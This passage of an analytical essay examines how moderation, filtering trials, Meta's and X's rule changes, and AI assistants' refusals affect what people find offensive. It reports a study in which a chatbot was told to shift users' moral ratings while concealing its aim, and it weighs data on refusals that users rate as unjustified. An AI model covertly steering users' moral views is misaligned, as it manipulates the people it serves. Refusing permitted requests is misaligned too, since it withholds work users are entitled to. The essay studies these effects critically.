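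Some evidence suggests that the shift in judgement involves more than how people use the answer keys. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract, reports that participants compared colours for similarity without having to name them. Their sense of which colours were alike also changed when 90% of the colours came from one category. The experiment does not show that this change lasted after it ended.

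Timing also makes these results harder to apply to online comments. Levari's participants saw dots less than a second apart and research proposals about five seconds apart, and the effect was smallest for the proposals. Devine and colleagues point out that people often make judgements outside the laboratory hours, days or months apart. They also suggest that people who take longer may be trying harder to be accurate, in which case careful readers would be less susceptible to the effect than the laboratory results imply.

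Telling people whether they were right can even reverse the shift. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) reduced the share of blue dots shown to 51 participants from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, the participants called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in Levari's earlier studies. When told after every dot whether they were correct, the same people called fewer dots blue.

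Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how rarely they answer "blue" and compensate, while people who get feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and become more cautious. In a second experiment, which used rounded and bumpy shapes, participants who had started with feedback stayed cautious after the feedback stopped and did not widen the category.

Ordinary readers seldom learn whether a remark was "really" offensive, so they are more like the participants without feedback. Paid raters may get feedback if their employer checks their work against comments with agreed labels. As offensive comments became rarer, these raters might miss a larger share of them while readers of the same site grew stricter.

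Albrecht and Spektor found a similar reversal in a small neural network trained to sort numbers between 0 and 1 into a low and a high category. High numbers made up about half of the first 500 training examples and a tenth of the next 500. In a test with few high numbers, the network classified only 61% of them correctly and hardly ever labelled a low number as high. It had narrowed the rare category, whereas Levari's participants had widened it. Albrecht and Spektor conclude that learning from a sequence of examples is not enough to produce the effect seen in humans.

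This is weak evidence about readers, because the network had learned from correct labels. Its behaviour matches what Lyu and colleagues found in people who were given feedback. A toxicity classifier also learns from labels, so if a platform filtered out most abuse and then retrained its classifier on the remaining comments, the new version might flag fewer borderline remarks.

Albrecht and Spektor also argue that social expectations may limit the effect, since other researchers had found it when people judged how thin women's bodies were, but not men's. They add that nobody had systematically tested what happens when a socially undesirable category becomes rarer. That claim seems too strong, because Levari and colleagues had tested this with threatening faces and unethical proposals.

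In 2024, Clearer Thinking, an organisation that repeats published psychology experiments, tried to reproduce the finding about women's bodies. In the original experiment, young women looked at 800 computer-generated pictures of bodies and judged whether each body was overweight. As thin bodies became more common, the women called more of the ambiguous bodies overweight. The replication, with 201 women compared with 419 in the original, found a much smaller shift that could be due to chance.

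Clearer Thinking does not regard this as strong evidence against the effect, because the original design made it hard to detect. The original researchers had expected pictures of bodies with a body mass index near 20 to be the most ambiguous. Women's judgements were in fact most changeable between about 23 and 32, and participants saw very few pictures in that range once most of the pictures showed thin bodies.

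The same thing could happen on a platform with a low threshold. If the filter hides most borderline remarks along with the severe ones, readers will see few remarks that they might judge differently. A change in their standards might then go unnoticed until someone showed them the kind of remark the filter had been hiding, as the site does in the zinger example.

### Less exposure and stronger reactions

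Research on desensitization has mostly examined what happens when people see more hate speech. Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018), in *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*, surveyed 1,007 Polish adults and 682 younger people and ran an experiment with 76 participants. According to The Journalist's Resource (2017), the adults rated six examples of verbal abuse on a seven-point scale from "not at all offensive" to "strongly offensive". Few studies in this area measure offensiveness judgements directly, as this survey did.

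Adults who came across hate speech more often tended to find the examples less offensive and to be more prejudiced against the groups it targeted. But the survey cannot show that exposure caused the difference, because people who mind hate speech less may spend more time where it is common. People who count few remarks as hate speech may also report having seen little of it, which would bias the result in the other direction.

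The experiment avoids these problems because the researchers decided who saw the hateful comments. They told students that the task was to assess the design and readability of five pages from discussion forums. The International Business Times reports that, for half of the students, one of the five comments on each page was hate speech against a minority. These students later found examples of hate speech less offensive than the other students did. *How Verbal Aggression Transforms Into Prejudice*, a feature from the International Society for Research on Aggression, describes the experiment as proof that exposure increases prejudice.

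Reading five hateful comments among 25 was enough to lower students' ratings of later comments, though the size of the effect is uncertain because each group had fewer than 40 people. Something other than desensitization may explain the result. These students had just read severe remarks and could compare the later ones with them, so range-frequency theory predicts the same lower ratings even if their emotions were not dulled.

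A later set of experiments fits desensitization better. PsyPost describes research in which people listened to either neutral recordings or recordings containing reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use about themselves. Conservative participants who had heard the slurs later rated hate speech as less offensive. Liberal participants showed no significant effect. If people had only been comparing one remark with another, hearing friendly uses of the slurs should have made hostile uses stand out more. The conservatives may have become used to the words, but may also have concluded that using them was acceptable, which would be a change in the norm they perceived.

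*Media of Contempt* (Soral, Liu and Bilewicz, 2020), another Polish survey, found that frequent social media users saw anti-Muslim hate speech as more normal than people who got their news from traditional media did. The researchers asked 1,060 adults about their sources of information and reached 628 of them again six months later for the questions about hate speech. They did not randomly assign anyone to use social media, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

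Survey results suggest that people get used to some kinds of hostility but not others. Barr, writing for the University of Vienna, summarises a panel study by Rinat Meerson, Kevin Koban and Jörg Matthes, who surveyed the Austrian public twice in 2023. They distinguished incivility (vulgar language or a harsh tone) from intolerance (discriminatory or exclusionary statements) and threats. People who encountered incivility more often were less supportive of moderating it, but support for acting against intolerance and threats stayed strong even among people who often saw them.

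Meerson and colleagues also found signs of greater sensitivity. The more often people saw hostile content of any kind, the more likely they were to answer it publicly or write to its author. Barr reports that frequent exposure did not affect how prevalent people thought such content was, but probably means how severe, since the survey asked about severity. If so, people who saw more incivility became less keen on moderation but did not find the incivility any milder. Incivility is what a platform is most likely to leave near its threshold, so this finding matters more for filtering than the findings about threats.

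Filtering takes hate speech away from people who are used to it, but none of these studies tested whether people's sensitivity returns after such a change. They may regain it more slowly than they lost it, or not at all, and adults who grew up with abusive comment sections may differ from those who have only known filtered ones.

### The Nextdoor trials

The best field evidence on filtering comes from the two trials that Grüning and Katsaros analysed, each with 100,000 Nextdoor members. In the first, in 2022, Nextdoor hid a comment only after a member had reported it and software had predicted that community moderators would vote to remove it. By then, most of the comment's eventual readers had often already seen it, and the filter cut views of offensive comments by only 12%. In the second trial, the faster filter based on Perspective cut views of offensive posts by 95%.

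Neither trial detected any change in how often people visited the site, how much they read or posted, or how many offensive posts and comments they wrote. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had a similar result for people whose Facebook comments were hidden, and these trials extend it to people who mostly read.

Grüning and Katsaros conclude that hidden filtering may not shape the norms that platforms want to influence. Their data do not support that conclusion, because the trials measured only behaviour. A member could come to find a curt reply offensive and still visit and post as often as before. Grüning and Katsaros acknowledge that filtering might have changed how members saw their neighbours.

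The measure closest to an offensiveness judgement was how often members reported posts they had seen. If filtering made members stricter, they should report more of the remaining posts. The second trial found no such increase, but there were only about three reports per thousand people in the filtered group, so even a doubling might have gone unnoticed. Filtering also removes the posts that people would be most likely to report, which could cancel out any rise in reports of milder ones.

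It is also uncertain whether the filter changed what members wrote. Grüning and Katsaros calculate that each trial could reliably detect a change of 0.02 standard deviations. For visits in the second trial, that is about 7% of the average, so the filter can have had little effect on them. But so few members write offensive comments that, for those comments, 0.02 standard deviations is about half the average. The filter could have reduced or increased offensive commenting by a quarter without the trial detecting it.

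Members also saw little offensive content to begin with. In the second trial, people in the control group saw an average of 0.09 offensive posts and 0.24 offensive comments. The paper calls such averages daily, but they make more sense as totals for the 60 days after the trial began. The same people averaged 12 visits, which would be implausible for a single day, since 69% of a subsample of 40,000 members had not visited Nextdoor at all in the previous month. If the figures are 60-day totals, the filter spared the average member about a quarter of one offensive item in two months.

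Whichever unit is right, only about one in 1,700 posts and one in 400 comments that these members viewed were offensive. By the range-frequency formula, hiding so few posts would raise the rank of any other post by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The theory therefore predicts almost no change in judgement on Nextdoor, unless members compare hostile posts mainly with one another or forget how bad posts can get. Perspective's scores determined what counted as offensive, and members may have minded many posts that scored below 0.70.

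Of the 40,000 people in the subsample, 2,828 had come across at least one offensive post or comment in the month before the second trial. Grüning and Katsaros analysed this group separately and found that filtering did not detectably change how often they visited or what they posted. The first trial enrolled people when they opened a thread containing a comment eligible for filtering, so its participants saw more offensive content. They saw about 2.4 offensive comments in 30 days without the filter and about 2.1 with it. Neither trial tested a strong filter on people who frequently saw offensive content.

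The filter was also partly visible. Members could switch from "Filter Comments" to "All Comments" under a post, although they did so less than 1% of the times the option appeared. Anyone who noticed the label could have guessed that Nextdoor disapproved of some comments, which would affect the injunctive part of a norm.

Grüning and Katsaros suggest that future trials could use experience sampling, in which people answer short questions during their daily lives. To detect a change in what people find offensive, researchers would need to recruit people who regularly see abusive remarks, filter those remarks for only some of them, and ask everyone to rate the same borderline comments at intervals. Another round of ratings some weeks after the filter was switched off would show whether any stricter standard had lasted.

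## What happened when platforms relaxed their rules

If moderation teaches people to object to certain remarks, looser moderation should make some people more tolerant. In the dot experiments by Levari and colleagues, people narrowed a category when examples of it became more common, which suggests the same effect. Moderation could therefore make new labels stricter or more lenient than older ones, depending on what platforms did in the years between.

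Twitter, now called X, began loosening its moderation in October 2022, and Meta did the same in January 2025. Unlike Nextdoor in its filtering trials, neither company kept a control group under the old rules. Meta rewrote its rules on what users may not post, while X mostly changed the penalties for breaking its rules.

### What Meta changed

On 7 January 2025, Meta rewrote its hate speech policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads and renamed it *Hateful Conduct*. The policy still covers direct attacks on people because of characteristics such as race, religion, sex or gender identity, but Meta deleted the claim that such speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion". Meta also added an exception for "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation", citing "political and religious discourse about transgenderism and homosexuality".

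| Kind of remark | Until January 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Calling gay or transgender people mentally ill | Against the rules | Expressly allowed |
| Describing women as household objects, or a transgender person as "it" | Against the rules | No longer on the list of violations |
| Denying that a protected group exists | Against the rules | No longer on the list |
| "I hate" or "I don't like", followed by a protected group | Against the rules | No longer on the list, though the introduction still rules out "expressions of contempt" |
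| Comparing Black people to farm equipment | Against the rules | Against the rules, under a different heading |
| "No X allowed!", where X is a protected group | Against the rules | Against the rules |

Some accounts overstated the change. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025), a memo for the Open Terms Archive, which tracks companies' terms of service, listed the farm equipment comparison among the remarks that Meta now allowed. Meta's marked-up text shows that the company still banned the comparison but had moved the ban to its list of harmful stereotypes.

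Other parts of the rewrite made public what moderators were already doing. The Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) explains that Meta's internal guidance had already permitted calls to exclude people from sports on the basis of gender. Similar calls about bathrooms had needed a specialist team's approval to stay up, but after January ordinary reviewers left them up. For sports, the new wording changed what users could learn about Meta's standards without changing what moderators removed. It could still affect the injunctive part of a norm, which is what people believe others approve of.

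The Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, published that ruling on 23 April 2025. It upheld Meta's decision to leave up two videos about transgender women and girls, but recommended removing the word "transgenderism" from the policy because rules should be neutral. Critics argue that the word presents being transgender as an ideology. In a June 2025 reply added to Meta's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), the company said it was assessing whether the change was feasible, and that clear rules might sometimes need language some people find offensive. It gave much the same answer in March 2026, according to The Advocate's *Meta continues using transphobic company language despite its Oversight Board’s warning*, and the word was still in the policy in late November. A company that uses a contested word in its rules may make the word seem acceptable, although many users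 will never read the policy.

### What X changed

Elon Musk completed the purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022. Stray (2026) recounts in *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* that within days the company stopped removing hateful posts and began showing them to fewer people instead. It also reinstated most of the accounts it had suspended. In April 2023 it dropped its rule against misgendering transgender people or using their former names.

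X's other written rules changed less. *Two years after the takeover* (2024), an analysis by the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, found that X had kept its general ban on attacking people for characteristics such as race or religion and had broadened its rules on violent threats. X also became stricter about the word "cisgender", which it now treats as a slur.

The penalties changed far more. The number of accounts X suspended for hateful conduct fell 98%, from 104,565 in the first half of 2022 to 2,326 in the second half of 2024. Under the slogan "Freedom of Speech, Not Freedom of Reach", X had replaced much of its visible moderation with something closer to filtering, although it labeled some of the posts it restricted. Authors would get fewer signs of disapproval, even if readers saw no more hateful posts than before.

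### The written rules of nine platforms

Karg's online archive, *Would it stay up?*, presents the hate speech rules of nine platforms from 2022 to 2026. It includes 29 versions that differ in what they prohibit or allow, or about 20 substantive changes in four years, not counting each platform's first version. Platforms had mostly been moving towards stricter rules before then. *Scope Creep*, The Future of Free Speech's review of eight platforms' policies, describes rules that grew broader up to 2023.

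Readers of Karg's site choose a test statement, and an AI model called CoPE checks it against every version of a platform's rule. Because the statement stays the same, a different result should reflect a change in the rule. Where a rule allows penalties milder than removal, as X's does, the model checks separately for removal, reduced reach and labelling. This matters for X, which changed its penalties more than its definitions.

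However, the model can misread a rule. Snapchat forbids content that "demeans, defames, or promotes discrimination" on grounds that include immigration status. Under three versions of this rule, CoPE flagged for removal a criticism of immigration policy that Karg had written as an example of acceptable speech. The archive also covers only written rules, so comparing X's definitions alone would not show that suspensions had nearly disappeared.

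### Hateful comments to politicians

*Safety Off*, a report by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), reported that hateful comments to US politicians on Facebook rose from 6,900 in the six months before Meta changed its speech rules to 30,000 in the six months after. WIRED, in *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026), and other outlets published these figures in June 2026.

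CCDH used two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, to classify nearly 8 million comments directed at 100 members of the House of Representatives, the 50 most-followed from each party. According to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, manual checks found the models about 79% accurate. If that figure refers to the comments the models flagged, around 6,000 of the 30,000 flagged comments were not hateful. Such errors could explain the increase only if they became more frequent after the change.

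Ynetnews also reports that the total number of comments in the sample grew from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, partly because Meta had started recommending political content again. The counts give a different impression when expressed as shares of these totals.

| Type of comment | Six months before | Six months after | Per 1,000 comments, before | Per 1,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
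| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

The share of hateful comments rose about 1.7 times rather than fourfold, and the share of bullying stayed the same. The raw counts still matter for the politicians, who received four times as many threats, but the shares better indicate how common hostility would have seemed to someone scrolling through the comments.

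The timing of the growth in comments also suggests that something besides the new rules contributed to it. The Jerusalem Post describes an Anti-Defamation League study of 337,763 comments on the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress. Daily comments, both hateful and harmless, increased significantly from 4 February 2025, four weeks after Meta announced its new policy.

CCDH judged comments from both periods by Meta's current rules, so newly permitted remarks did not add to the rise. Weaker enforcement is a likelier cause. Meta's automated systems removed 35 million items in the six months before the change and 17.2 million in the six months after. Researchers can collect only the comments a platform leaves up, so the share of hateful comments could have risen even if users were writing the same things as before.

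Meta told WIRED that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased during 2025. Prevalence is Meta's estimate of the share of all views that go to content breaking its current rules. Meta's claim and CCDH's could both be true, because CCDH counted comments to 100 politicians and Meta estimates views across its platforms. If people saw more posts calling gay people mentally ill, Meta's figure would not rise, because those posts no longer break the rules. Meta also announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that future estimates would use AI tools.

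### Counting posts and counting views on X

In the most thorough study of X, *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) counted hateful posts from January 2022 to June 2023. They collected posts containing words from a list of slurs and similar terms, kept those that Perspective scored at 0.7 or above for toxicity, and removed sexually explicit ones. In a manual check of 100 of the remaining posts, 91 were clearly harmful. The weekly number of hateful posts was about 50% higher after Musk bought the platform than before, while overall posting rose by 8%.

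Musk claimed the opposite in November 2022, publishing a graph in which views of hate speech were a third lower than before a spike around his purchase of the platform. X never explained how it had defined hate speech or produced the graph.

The number of hateful posts can rise while total views of them fall. Suppose users wrote 1,000 hateful posts a week before the purchase, each seen 100 times, and 1,500 a week afterwards. X stated in July 2023 that posts it had restricted for hateful conduct received 81% fewer views than ordinary posts. If X restricted all 1,500, each would get about 19 views, and the weekly total would drop from 100,000 to 28,500. If it restricted only a quarter of them, the total would rise to about 120,000. In this example, total views would fall only if X restricted more than about two fifths of the hateful posts, and outsiders do not know what share it actually restricted.

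The 81% figure may also exaggerate the effect of the restrictions, because hateful posts might have attracted fewer views than ordinary ones anyway. The analytics firm Sprinklr compared toxic and non-toxic posts containing slurs in early 2023 and found that the toxic ones got about a third as much engagement. Stray takes this as apparent evidence that X's approach was working, but Sprinklr examined only two months, both after the purchase, so its analysis cannot show whether reach had fallen.

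Hickey and colleagues had no view counts from before the purchase, so they used likes instead. Likes on hateful posts rose by 70%, more than the number of those posts did, which suggests that the average hateful post was not reaching fewer people. But if X's users had become more sympathetic to such posts, the same number of views would have produced more likes.

Views are a better measure for studying how exposure changes readers' judgements than post counts, which better reflect what authors think they can get away with.

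### Three explanations for a rise

Some of the increase may come from users who already held hostile views and now felt free to post them. *X-posing Free Speech* (Arun, Chhatani and colleagues, 2024) examined 6,168 accounts that had each posted at least three hateful tweets in the two months around Musk's purchase. The hateful share of these accounts' tweets rose by 32.6% after the purchase. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) similarly found that, among users who posted hateful tweets in October or November 2022, the proportion of hate speech quadrupled immediately after the purchase. Both samples could include new or reinstated accounts, so neither isolates people who had been on the platform throughout.

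The speed of the change supports this explanation. In one count that Stray cites, tweets containing hateful terms rose from 84 an hour in the week before the purchase to 398 an hour just after midnight on 28 October. The surge soon died down. It began before X had rewritten its rules, and people's sense of what is offensive is unlikely to change overnight. More likely, users expected fewer penalties or wanted to test the new owner.

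A platform's users can also change. People left X for Mastodon, Threads and Bluesky while suspended accounts returned. Barrie's *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) analysed about 4.9 million tweets from politically contentious accounts and found that engagement with them grew substantially after Musk bought the platform. Barrie attributes this to greater activity by "a newly sympathetic user base". The study did not measure hate speech, and the newly active users may not have been new to the platform. Still, if researchers recruited raters from X's users in 2021 and again in 2025, turnover alone might make the second group's labels more lenient, even though nobody had changed their mind.

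The remaining explanation is that people came to find the same remarks less offensive. Testing this would require asking comparable people to judge identical remarks before and after a rule change, and no published survey appears to have done so for Meta or X. UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* (2025) presents a survey in which three campaign groups asked 7,000 Meta users, mostly women and LGBTQ people, about their exposure to harmful content and feelings of safety, but only after the change. Reports of exposure are also hard to interpret, because someone who had become more tolerant might notice less harmful content in the same feed.

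Respondents to New Zealand's 2025 broadcasting survey gave stricter answers, which is slight evidence against a general loosening of attitudes after X changed hands. However, the survey did not cover X's users separately.

Opinion may also have changed before the rules did. When Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's new policy, he said it would remove restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender that were "out of touch with mainstream discourse". If he was right, some users had already become more tolerant, and later labels would partly reflect that earlier change rather than the new rules. On X, hateful posts began to increase before Elon Musk bought the platform. Stray links a peak in anti-LGBTQ posts in spring 2022 to the debate over the "Don't Say Gay" bill, and another in April 2023 to the backlash against the beer brand Bud Light for paying a transgender influencer.

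## How assistants' refusals and moral comments affect users' judgements

Many people may notice when a platform removes a comment or rewrites its rules, but an assistant's refusal reaches only the person who made the request. If a reader of the news site in the zinger example asks an assistant to write a sarcastic put-down of another commenter and it declines, the reader may take the refusal as a sign that the put-down would be offensive, or may decide that the software is prudish.

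Refusing is only one way an assistant can respond to a risky request. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts assistants' responses into five types, which the table applies to the put-down.

| Response | What the reader gets | What the reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | The put-down | Remarks like this are acceptable |
| Partial compliance | General remarks about sarcasm, with no put-down and no mention that anything is missing | Very little, unless they notice the gap |
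| Redirection | A refusal, with an offer to write a polite reply instead | The put-down is out of bounds and a polite reply is not |
| Refusal with a reason | A refusal on the grounds that the put-down could hurt the other commenter | The put-down is wrong because it hurts someone |
| Flat refusal | "I can't help with that" | The request broke some rule |

Partial compliance is much like filtering, because the assistant leaves out part of what the user asked for without saying so. A refusal with a reason is closer to a deletion with a public explanation. If an assistant refuses to write something sarcastic about a person and gives no reason, the user cannot tell whether the problem was the sarcasm, the person it was aimed at, or a misreading of the request.

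It is also unclear whose disapproval a refusal expresses. A forum moderator at least claims to act for the forum's members, whereas an assistant's refusal shows what a company allows its product to write. A refusal should change users' beliefs about what others disapprove of (the injunctive part of a norm) only if they think the company's rules match other people's views. Users may see only the application of a rule, not a social judgement, as Zhou and colleagues suggested of bots on Reddit. But assistants can answer follow-up questions and defend a refusal at length, which may make them seem more like a person with an opinion.

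### OpenAI's rules on moralizing

OpenAI (2025) sets out how its assistants should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, it tells them never to be preachy when they refuse, and gives a request for racist jokes as an example. In the approved answer, the assistant explains in one sentence that it doesn't write content insulting people over race or ethnicity, then offers other jokes. In the rejected answer, it says it cannot in good conscience condone racism and reminds the user to treat everyone with kindness. A user would learn from either answer that racist jokes are off limits, so the approved answer still conveys disapproval of the jokes even though it doesn't rebuke the user.

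OpenAI also wants fewer flat refusals. Since GPT-5, it has trained its models to explain briefly why they can't answer in full and then to help as far as the rules allow. If a user asks for a flatmate advertisement that excludes white people, the assistant should write it without the exclusion and explain that excluding them would be discriminatory. If the user asks to exclude parents, the assistant should write the advertisement as requested. The assistant must not insult people for their race, religion or sexuality, but it may mock a short, balding professor who asks for a "roast". It may also translate, summarise or classify offensive text that the user supplies.

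OpenAI's Model Spec asks assistants to describe the main views on contested moral questions without taking a side, because they should "assist humanity, not … shape it". They should, however, state plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong. Yet the Model Spec also describes refusing to discuss a polarizing topic as a form of agenda that endorses the status quo, and helping someone with a declared illegal aim as an implicit endorsement of that aim.

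In one of the document's examples, a user in the United States asks whether Black lives matter, and then whether all lives matter. The assistant answers yes to both, but adds that people who rejected the premise of the Black Lives Matter movement have used the phrase "all lives matter". If someone asks the second question in Korean, without that context, the assistant just answers yes. The added note doesn't criticise the user, but it could change whether they find the phrase offensive, because it explains what a speaker might mean by it. A ban on preaching doesn't prevent this kind of influence, and few people would want it to.

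OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec's rules as a target that the company's models do not yet fully meet. OpenAI doesn't want to train models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because that would leave it "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But it has to make some moral judgements to decide which insults an assistant may write, and it concedes that defining "helpful and safe" involves value-laden decisions. Those decisions may also differ between users, as OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for people aged 13 to 17.

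Some evidence suggests that models from 2025 followed the rule against preaching fairly well. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against published rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average against the company's own rules. OpenAI's models did better at avoiding judgemental refusals than at avoiding political manipulation. The main scores may be too high, because the same model wrote the answers and graded them.

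### How people rate different refusals

Zheng and colleagues asked 480 adults in the United States to put eight requests each to a series of chatbots, which produced 3,840 evaluations. The researchers had generated the chatbots' answers in advance with GPT-4o. The requests came from a set of 20 that sounded neutral and covered offensive language, dangerous topics, false information and privacy. For each request, participants imagined having a harmless or harmful motive. For example, they asked for classic jokes either as a humorist compiling a coffee table book or as someone looking for jokes that might offend particular groups.

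For half of the participants, the chatbots answered harmless requests in full and gave one of the four weaker responses to harmful ones. The other half saw the reverse. After each response, participants rated how ethically appropriate it was, given their motive, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Response | Average ethical rating | Average frustration |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.96 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 5.34 | 3.41 |
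| Refusal with a reason | 4.51 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 4.25 | 4.57 |
| Flat refusal | 3.60 | 5.15 |

The type of response explained about 22% of the variation in the ethical ratings, while the user's motive explained 0.04%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that users' motives hardly matter.

The second figure understates the effect of motive, because a harmful motive raised some ratings and lowered others. The coefficients in the paper imply that when the motive was harmful, participants rated the four weaker responses about 0.45 points higher on average and full compliance about 0.3 points lower. These differences nearly cancel out in an overall average. For flat refusals alone, motive made a difference of about 1.1 points, still less than half the gap between flat refusal and full compliance, so the type of response mattered more.

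Zheng and colleagues also infer that what models do shapes what people believe models should do. Their ratings don't support this, because participants rated the response they had just seen, and people can rate one response higher than another without changing their standards. To test whether responses alter people's standards, researchers would have to show different responses to different people and then ask everyone to rate the same one. The survey did ask separately how far the chatbot should have complied, but the figure of 0.219 comes from the question about the response itself. Participants also did not rate how offensive the jokes, lyrics or memes were.

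The study is more useful as a guide to which refusals people may resent. Users who find a refusal frustrating and unjustified have a reason to dismiss the judgement it implies. But participants were acting out someone else's motives, so people with a real task might react more strongly.

Participants were least bothered by partial compliance, which would also teach them the least about a norm. If developers adopted it widely, assistants would move from something like visible moderation towards something like filtering. The nine models that Zheng and colleagues tested used partial compliance less often than other kinds of refusal, and the reward models that developers use to score answers during training often ranked it last. OpenAI's preference for a brief explanation also favours visible moderation, since the user finds out that the assistant has withheld something.

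### A chatbot with instructions to persuade

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, to rate the same eight acts more than once on a scale from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). Two of the acts were rude remarks: a man loudly tells his wife that the dinner she cooked tastes awful, and a student calls her professor a fool during a class. Others included a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and a father requiring his son to become a pilot. The paper does not give separate results for the two remarks.

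After rating an act, each participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the eight acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating. For the other four, it chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

The researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5. The chatbot was supposed to use questions and comparisons and never reveal its aim. It would bring up foreseeable harm or neglected alternatives to make users stricter, and the motives of the person being judged or the pressure that person was under to make them more lenient.

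The averages below come from the 26 people who had conversations in both directions and completed the follow-up.

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral chat | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Among all 47 people who returned, arguments for leniency lowered the average from 7.48 to 6.98, and it was 6.81 two weeks later. Views on how much punishment the person deserved changed much less consistently. If judgements of offensiveness work the same way, a conversation could persuade someone that a remark is more offensive without making them want a moderator to remove it.

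The main difficulty is that the first rating determined which way the chatbot argued. Suppose someone's rating of the rude husband varies with their mood and is equally likely to be 4, 5 or 6. If they start with a 6, the chatbot argues for leniency, and if they start with a 4, it argues for strictness. In both cases their next rating will average 5, even if they ignore every word. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The flat line for neutral chats doesn't rule it out, because that group mixes high first ratings, which would tend to fall, with low ones, which would tend to rise.

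Teng and colleagues anticipated the objection and split the neutral-chat ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below it. Just after the conversations, neither set had changed significantly, but ratings of the acts the chatbot had argued about had changed significantly. This answers the objection well for the immediate effect.

The evidence for the two-week effect is less convincing. Teng and colleagues take it as proof of lasting persuasion that the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about where they were. But by then the high ratings in the neutral group had also fallen, as regression to the mean predicts, so the gap between the two was narrowing. To isolate a lasting effect, they would need to compare the change from the first rating to the last for acts that started at similar levels. Their published check covers only the change between the second rating and the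 third.

The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, except in cases that started at exactly 5. Discussing an act for five minutes might moderate people's opinions whichever side the chatbot takes, and comparison with a chat about cats doesn't test for that. Teng and colleagues could have separated this effect from persuasion by choosing the direction at random for every act, or by adding a chatbot that discussed the act without taking a side.

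The paper also suggests that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, since they rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, because people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still enjoy the conversation.

### Assistants with fixed moral principles

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) assigned people to assistants at random, which avoided the problem of causal direction. (The lead researcher is not the Lyu who studied feedback and coloured dots.) They built two assistants on GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules, such as not harming an innocent person, and the other favoured whatever produced the most overall good.

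In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with their assigned assistant before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone. In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would bring about a greater good, so judging by rules and judging by outcomes would lead to opposite answers. In the other half, the act would do too little good to justify the harm, so it would be wrong by either standard.

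Comparing the two halves allows researchers to estimate two separate tendencies. The usual formulas are:

U = A − B

D = B / (1 − U)

A is the share of harmful acts that a person rejects when judging by outcomes and judging by rules would both reject them, and B is the share they reject when the two approaches conflict. U measures how far outcomes guide the person's answers, and D measures how far rules guide them when outcomes don't. Someone with an A of 90% and a B of 50% has a U of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a D of 0.5 / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83. D can't be calculated for anyone who always follows outcomes, because the formula would divide by zero, and Lyu and colleagues excluded the few participants who did so.

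The two groups had almost equal scores before the conversations. Just afterwards, those who had talked with the rule-based assistant scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rule-based thinking than the other group, and those who had talked with the outcome-based assistant scored 0.98 higher on outcome-based thinking. Two weeks later, the gaps had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73, drops of about two fifths and a quarter, though Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight.

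The experiment had no group without an assistant, so it provides better evidence of a difference between the two assistants' effects than of the size of either effect. Because participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, some may have remembered the assistant's arguments about a particular case without adopting its general approach.

The second experiment, with 274 people in the United States, did include a group that judged the dilemmas without an assistant. People who used the rule-based assistant scored 0.77 standard deviations higher than this group on rule-based thinking, and those who used the outcome-based assistant scored 0.67 higher on outcome-based thinking. This experiment had no follow-up, so the evidence that the effects persist comes only from the first one.

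Participants then gave their views on 11 proposed policies, including mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia, which the assistants had not been told to promote. A statistical analysis linked the rise in rule-based thinking to lower agreement with 10 of the policies. It found no such link for the outcome-based assistant. If the link is causal, a conversation about one moral question can affect judgements about others, so an assistant's comment on one insult might change how a user sees a whole class of insults. But people who already think more in terms of rules may also oppose these policies for other reasons, such as religious belief. Randomly assigning participants to an assistant does not rule out this explanation for the link between rule-based thinking and policy views.

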